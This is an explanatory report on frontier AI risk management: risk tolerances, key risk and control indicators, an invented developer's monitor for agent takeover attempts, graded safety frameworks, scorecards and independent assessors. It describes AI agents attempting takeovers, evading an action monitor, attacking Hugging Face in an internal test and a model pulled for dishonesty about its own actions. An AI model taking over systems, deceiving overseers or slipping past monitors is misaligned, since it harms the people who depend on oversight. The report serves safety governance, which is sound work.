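*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out how SaferAI would derive thresholds for AI. A developer starts with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that it commits not to exceed. It then chooses key risk indicators (KRIs) and key control indicators (KCIs). A KRI is a measurable stand-in for the level of a risk, such as a model's score on a dangerous-capability test, and a KCI is one for how well a safeguard works. Once the KRI crosses its threshold, the KCI must reach a stated level, and if it can't, development stops until it does.

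In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a collection of hacking tasks, must maintain level 3 on a scale of security against theft. This requirement is meant to keep the annual risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold depend on each other, so setting any two also sets the third.

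The invented developer can work this out for its action monitor. Suppose it accepts at most a 1% annual chance that agents take over outside systems at scale. Its KRI is the number of takeover attempts it expects in a year, estimated from simulated tests of each new model. Its KCI is the share of attempts that the monitor misses. The other three barriers all fail on 2% of attempts (20% × 20% × 50%), so if failures are independent:

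highest acceptable miss rate = 1% ÷ (attempts a year × 2%)

| Expected attempts a year | Highest acceptable miss rate | Monitor that misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | Good enough |
| 10 | 5% | Just good enough |
| 20 | 2.5% | Not good enough, so work stops |

If a new model would attempt 20 takeovers a year, the developer has to improve the monitor or another barrier, give fewer workloads network access and credentials, or withhold the model. Campos and colleagues point out that developers have few safeguards against the most severe risks, so in practice they often have to limit the model's capabilities.

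The rule must also specify whether the threshold applies to the measured miss rate or to its upper confidence limit. Five misses in 100 staged attempts give an estimate of 5%, but the 95% upper limit is slightly above 10%, which would fail even the first row. With 50 misses in 1,000 attempts, the upper limit falls to about 6%. Using the upper limit is safer and gives the developer a reason to test more.

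Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the risk tolerance, as they do in aviation. They found no AI developer that had explicitly set one in this way. A developer without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders have to guess that level from its safeguards.

The method depends on the accuracy of its risk model, and Campos and colleagues concede that linking capabilities to risks quantitatively remains difficult. A 1% tolerance also doesn't limit total risk if it covers only the paths in the developer's diagram. If unknown paths add 2% a year, as in the earlier example, the developer is over its limit before counting any takeover attempts.

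### Tying each metric to a claim

A safety case applies only to a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The context changes whenever a developer updates the model or gives it new tools, so an argument that was sound when written may be wrong a few months later.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, addresses the same problem with safety performance indicators. Each indicator ties a metric and a threshold to one claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and neither does any conclusion that depends on it, even if nobody has been hurt.

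| Claim in the invented developer's safety case | Indicator | Result that undermines the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attempt at most ten takeovers a year on average | Stopped attempts and potential catastrophes in the register | 16 or more in 12 months |
| The monitor reads every high-risk workload | Daily comparison of two independent lists | One workload missing |
| The monitor misses at most 5% of attempts | Monthly staged attempts | Ten misses in 100 |
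| Shutdown works without the monitor | Drills with the monitor's alerts turned off | One drill in which the person on duty hears nothing |

The first threshold is 16 because counts vary by chance. If the true average were ten a year, the count would reach 16 or more in only about one year in 20.

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) proposed using these indicators for AI, in a system that would link the safety case to live measurements and alert the developer when a claim no longer holds. OpenAI already has a switch that could act on such an alert. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research task that uses a model as an agent needs an approved safety case, and the software that runs the model must get permission from the Control Room before it produces an answer. If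 the Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests from frontier research. A developer could withdraw permission automatically when an indicator undermines a claim in the task's safety case.

### Twelve frameworks graded

SaferAI has also graded developers' published frameworks against its method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria in four areas. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% on one where it gave decent information with important gaps, and 100% on one where its treatment was exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed all 780.

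| Area | Median score | Score if one developer adopted the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A developer could score three times the median by copying what others have already written. The gap is largest in governance, probably because AI companies can borrow risk committees and internal audits from banks and airlines, while nobody has yet worked out how to set good thresholds for AI.

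The 54% is probably somewhat too high. Taking the best of twelve scores on each criterion also selects the graders' most generous judgements. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers, and strong promises restrict such a company less if its models are not yet dangerous. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

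A more basic limitation is that the scores describe documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may do more or less than it promises. They also checked whether a framework contains a threshold but did not assess the threshold's quality.

These problems hardly matter for control thresholds, however, because no developer scored above 10% for setting numerical thresholds for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A developer that combined every best practice in the industry would still have no such threshold.

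### What three leading developers have committed to

Stelling and colleagues examined Anthropic's May 2025 framework, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL), which get stricter as models become more capable.

| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security needed against theft | Undefined for ASL-4 | No statement of what is sufficient | Security levels from RAND, a research institute, matched to capability thresholds |
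| Standard for misuse safeguards | At ASL-3, attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently; undefined for ASL-4 | Goals for jailbreak resistance, monitoring and access for vetted users | A list of measures that it "may include" |
| Numerical threshold for those safeguards | None | None | None |
| If safeguards fall short | Pause training of more capable models | Halt further development at the Critical threshold | No clear, binding commitment to halt |
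| Allowance for competitors' conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The provision in the last row weakens the others. If a developer may accept more risk because a competitor has weaker safeguards, each company that lowers its standards gives the rest a reason to follow. Developers respond that if one company stops development alone, it loses its lead to less careful competitors.

Google DeepMind's security levels are the closest to a usable control threshold, because an outsider could in principle check whether a company has reached a given level. But version 3.0 of DeepMind's safety framework is vaguer on monitoring than its predecessor. It says only that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", whereas the earlier version said that red-teaming would update them.

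Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026. The new version drops the promise to pause unilaterally, although Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length. Anthropic's risk reports now discuss its controls in much more detail than the frameworks do. But because the ratings are given in words rather than numbers, outsiders could see a rating fall between reports without knowing whether it had fallen far enough to require a pause.

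OpenAI's commitments have changed most. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's leaders have the final say on what is sufficient. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

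The same month, OpenAI adopted a rule with a deadline. If an alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rule applies to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who want to continue now have to show that the alert is false, which they did not have to do in June. But the rule limits only how long a detected problem can go on, so OpenAI could comply with it even if its monitor missed half of all attacks.

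Under OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases for training, developers should track how often models recognise a test and set thresholds that block a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also keep agents' records in storage that nobody can alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety, would review each safety case, and that any one of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

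The veto is a real change from a system in which leaders can accept the remaining risk themselves. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 88% of the time. But reviewers who all report to the same chief executive are less independent than this calculation assumes. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

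OpenAI has stopped work several times since July, but not always because of a published threshold. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on asking for permission, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The decision may well have been right, but if OpenAI had released the model, outsiders could not have pointed to a published threshold that it had violated.

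The most recent proposal resembles SaferAI's pairs. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies should have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. According to the Greek trade site InfoCom, the main risk indicator would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, companies would have to show how well people can monitor the model.

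Perplexity is a questionable measure to base a threshold on. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without crossing the threshold. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published values, because the company calculates them with internal code.

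### A one-page scorecard

The invented developer needs to report its measures to managers in a form that leads to decisions. The scorecard below covers four weeks and 800 high-risk workloads. Severe events are so rare that the scorecard reports them over 12 months instead.

| Group | Measure | Result | 95% interval | Trigger and state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe events | Catastrophes | 0 | Up to 3 a year | Any one; not reached |
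| Severe events | Potential catastrophes | 1 | 0.2 to 5.7 a year | Any one; work stopped in spring and has restarted |
| Severe events | Stopped attempts | 5 to 7, as reviewers disagree on two | 2 to 14 a year | 16 a year, together with potential catastrophes; not reached |
| Severe events | Exposures | 3, the largest with 80 workloads a week | 1 to 9 a year | Any still open; none |
| Critical controls | Permission limits | On 800 of 800 workloads; 18 of 100 staged attempts got through | 11% to 27% | 30 of 100; not reached |
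| Critical controls | Network isolation | On 800 of 800 workloads; 22 of 100 staged attempts got through | 14% to 31% | 30 of 100; not reached |
| Critical controls | Action monitor | On 799 of 800 workloads; missed 7 of 100 staged attempts | 3% to 14% | One unmonitored workload or ten misses; **work stopped** |
| Critical controls | Human shutdown | Available for 800 of 800 workloads; 1 of 4 drills failed | 1% to 81% | Two failed drills; not reached |
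| Early warnings | Staged attempts contained before the deadline | 91 of 100 | 84% to 96% | Fewer than 85; not reached |
| Early warnings | Oldest unreviewed alert | 9 days | – | 14 days; not reached |
| Minor incidents | Incidents in the ordinary log | 31 | 22 to 44 | No stop trigger; staff look for shared causes |

The scorecard has no total because a total could hide a serious failure. One agent with network access and credentials ran without a monitor, but average coverage across the four controls would still be 3,199 out of 3,200, or 99.97%. High-risk work has to stop until staff find out why that agent wasn't monitored. For the same reason, a fall in minor incidents can't make up for a failure higher in the table.

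The intervals also affect what managers do next. The shutdown failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 81%, a range too wide to be useful, so the obvious response is to run more drills. The monitor's seven misses are compatible with its 5% target, but the platform manager still has to investigate because there were more than five.

### Deepwater Horizon and pay for low counts

Managers whose pay depends on a figure will try harder to improve it, and they may do so without improving safety. On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. BP had hired the rig from its owner, Transocean, and managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that cost working time. Hours before the explosion, the people running the operation had misread a pressure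 test and concluded that the well was sealed.

Transocean's 2011 report to shareholders called 2010 the company's best year ever for safety performance, by its own statistical measures. Its executives received about two-thirds of the maximum safety bonus and gave the money away after a public outcry.

For a company with 18,000 full-time workers, roughly Transocean's size, 11 deaths add only 0.06 to the total recordable incident rate. Transocean's bonus formula also included the potential severity of incidents, but it added the scores across the company, so fewer ordinary incidents could offset a disaster. There is no proof that the bonuses contributed to the explosion, but the case is evidence that a bonus formula can fail to reflect a catastrophe even after it has happened.

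Bonuses for low incident counts may also discourage reporting. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed occupational health practitioners for *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process Could Improve the Accuracy of Worker Injury and Illness Data* (2009). More than a third said they had been pressured to undertreat workers so that an injury would not have to be recorded. The pressure came from employers worried about costs and contracts, and from workers afraid of losing their jobs or a reward.

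Direct evidence about bonuses is weaker. *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (GAO, 2012) found only two studies that had tested whether incentive schemes reduce reporting, and neither found an effect. Experts still told the GAO that rewards for low injury rates could discourage reporting. Unreported injuries are hard to detect, so two negative studies are not very reassuring.

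An AI developer should be especially wary of such rewards because it has so few severe events to learn from. If the invented developer paid a bonus for having no more than two stopped attempts a year, its register could improve simply because staff did not report the rest.

A strict stop rule can create similar pressure. Under OpenAI's August rule, staff can avoid a pause by declaring an alert false within 30 minutes, and someone with a deadline may be too quick to do so. To discourage this, a person outside the team can re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts.

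Rewarding work on the controls is safer. OpenAI's September guidelines would make the managers in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case and for their response to incidents, and would count both in performance reviews. The invented developer could also pay the platform manager for high coverage and for low miss rates in tests that someone else designs, but never for a low number of reports. Paying for a high number of reports would be no better, because staff would fill the register with trivial events.

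Staff also need to know that speaking up is safe. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic promised to provide an anonymous channel for reporting breaches, protect staff from retaliation, and not use contracts that stop them from raising safety concerns in public. G42 also promised anonymous reporting, but most frameworks contained little about protecting staff who speak up.

### Who checks the figures

The developer supplies everything on the scorecard and has reasons to prefer good results. The first check is internal. Campos and colleagues want each risk to have an owner, with a board to oversee senior managers' decisions and an audit function independent of both. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit. Existing audits can also overlook whether controls work. Anthropic's 2025 framework provided for outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance". A reviewer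 could confirm that the monthly monitor test took place without checking whether the monitor passed.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access". OpenAI's four agreements followed in November:

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; extra conditions on talking to staff |
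| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed; a broader test of the monitors still needs agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

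These are substantial investigations by capable organisations, and METR will choose its own priorities within the run. But the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the four is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), no assessor has access to Slack, where they could see what worries employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

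OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to work more closely with them. Restricting which staff assessors can contact still matters, because an assessor who could talk only to approved employees might never have met the people who saw the early warnings of the Hugging Face attack.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. According to thezvi, the stated grounds for the dismissals involved sharing information during an outside safety project. He takes no position on whether they were justified, but expects them to make other employees more cautious with assessors.

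Outside checks can find faults that a developer has missed even after tightening security. In October, after OpenAI had restarted frontier training with additional safeguards, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems (Singh, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

OpenAI links its agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes an assessor's findings can end the arrangement. Laws such as California's SB 53 are harder to escape. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give developers a reason to stay vague,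 because a promise of "appropriate monitoring" is much harder to break than a promise of a miss rate below 5%. A law could remove this incentive by requiring every framework to contain measurable control thresholds.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate matters most for measuring controls, because the Commission would not have to accept the developer's own figures.

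Legal rules can still miss the places where controls are weakest. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework applies to released models and only in some cases to internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

More rules may follow. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capabilities, as Lehane (2026) explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It could set industry-wide definitions of a staged attempt or a high-risk workload, as the American Petroleum Institute did for refinery releases. But its founders would be writing standards for themselves, so outsiders should look closely at who else gets a vote.

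### Publication and confidentiality

Publishing the scorecard would let outsiders see whether a control is getting weaker and whether work stopped when a trigger required it to. If several developers used the same definitions, customers and regulators could compare their scorecards. Publication also makes it harder to weaken a threshold quietly. When xAI revised its framework in August 2025, Stelling and colleagues could identify the promises it had dropped only because both versions were public.

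There are good reasons to keep some of the information confidential. An attacker who knew which attacks the monitor misses would use them, and so might a model whose training data described them. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Staff may report near misses less openly if they expect their reports to be used in a lawsuit, and a company that publishes honest figures may look worse than a rival that publishes none. If the public figures affect sales, managers also have a reason to make the tests easier.

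Most of the danger comes from publishing the details. An attacker learns little from knowing that the monitor missed seven of 100 staged attempts, but a lot from a description of those seven. The invented developer could therefore publish its coverage, miss rates, intervals and triggers every month, and give the descriptions only to assessors and regulators until it has fixed the faults. The assessors should choose the staged attempts, so that the developer can't improve its figures by making the test easier.

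Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is an early attempt at such a compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.
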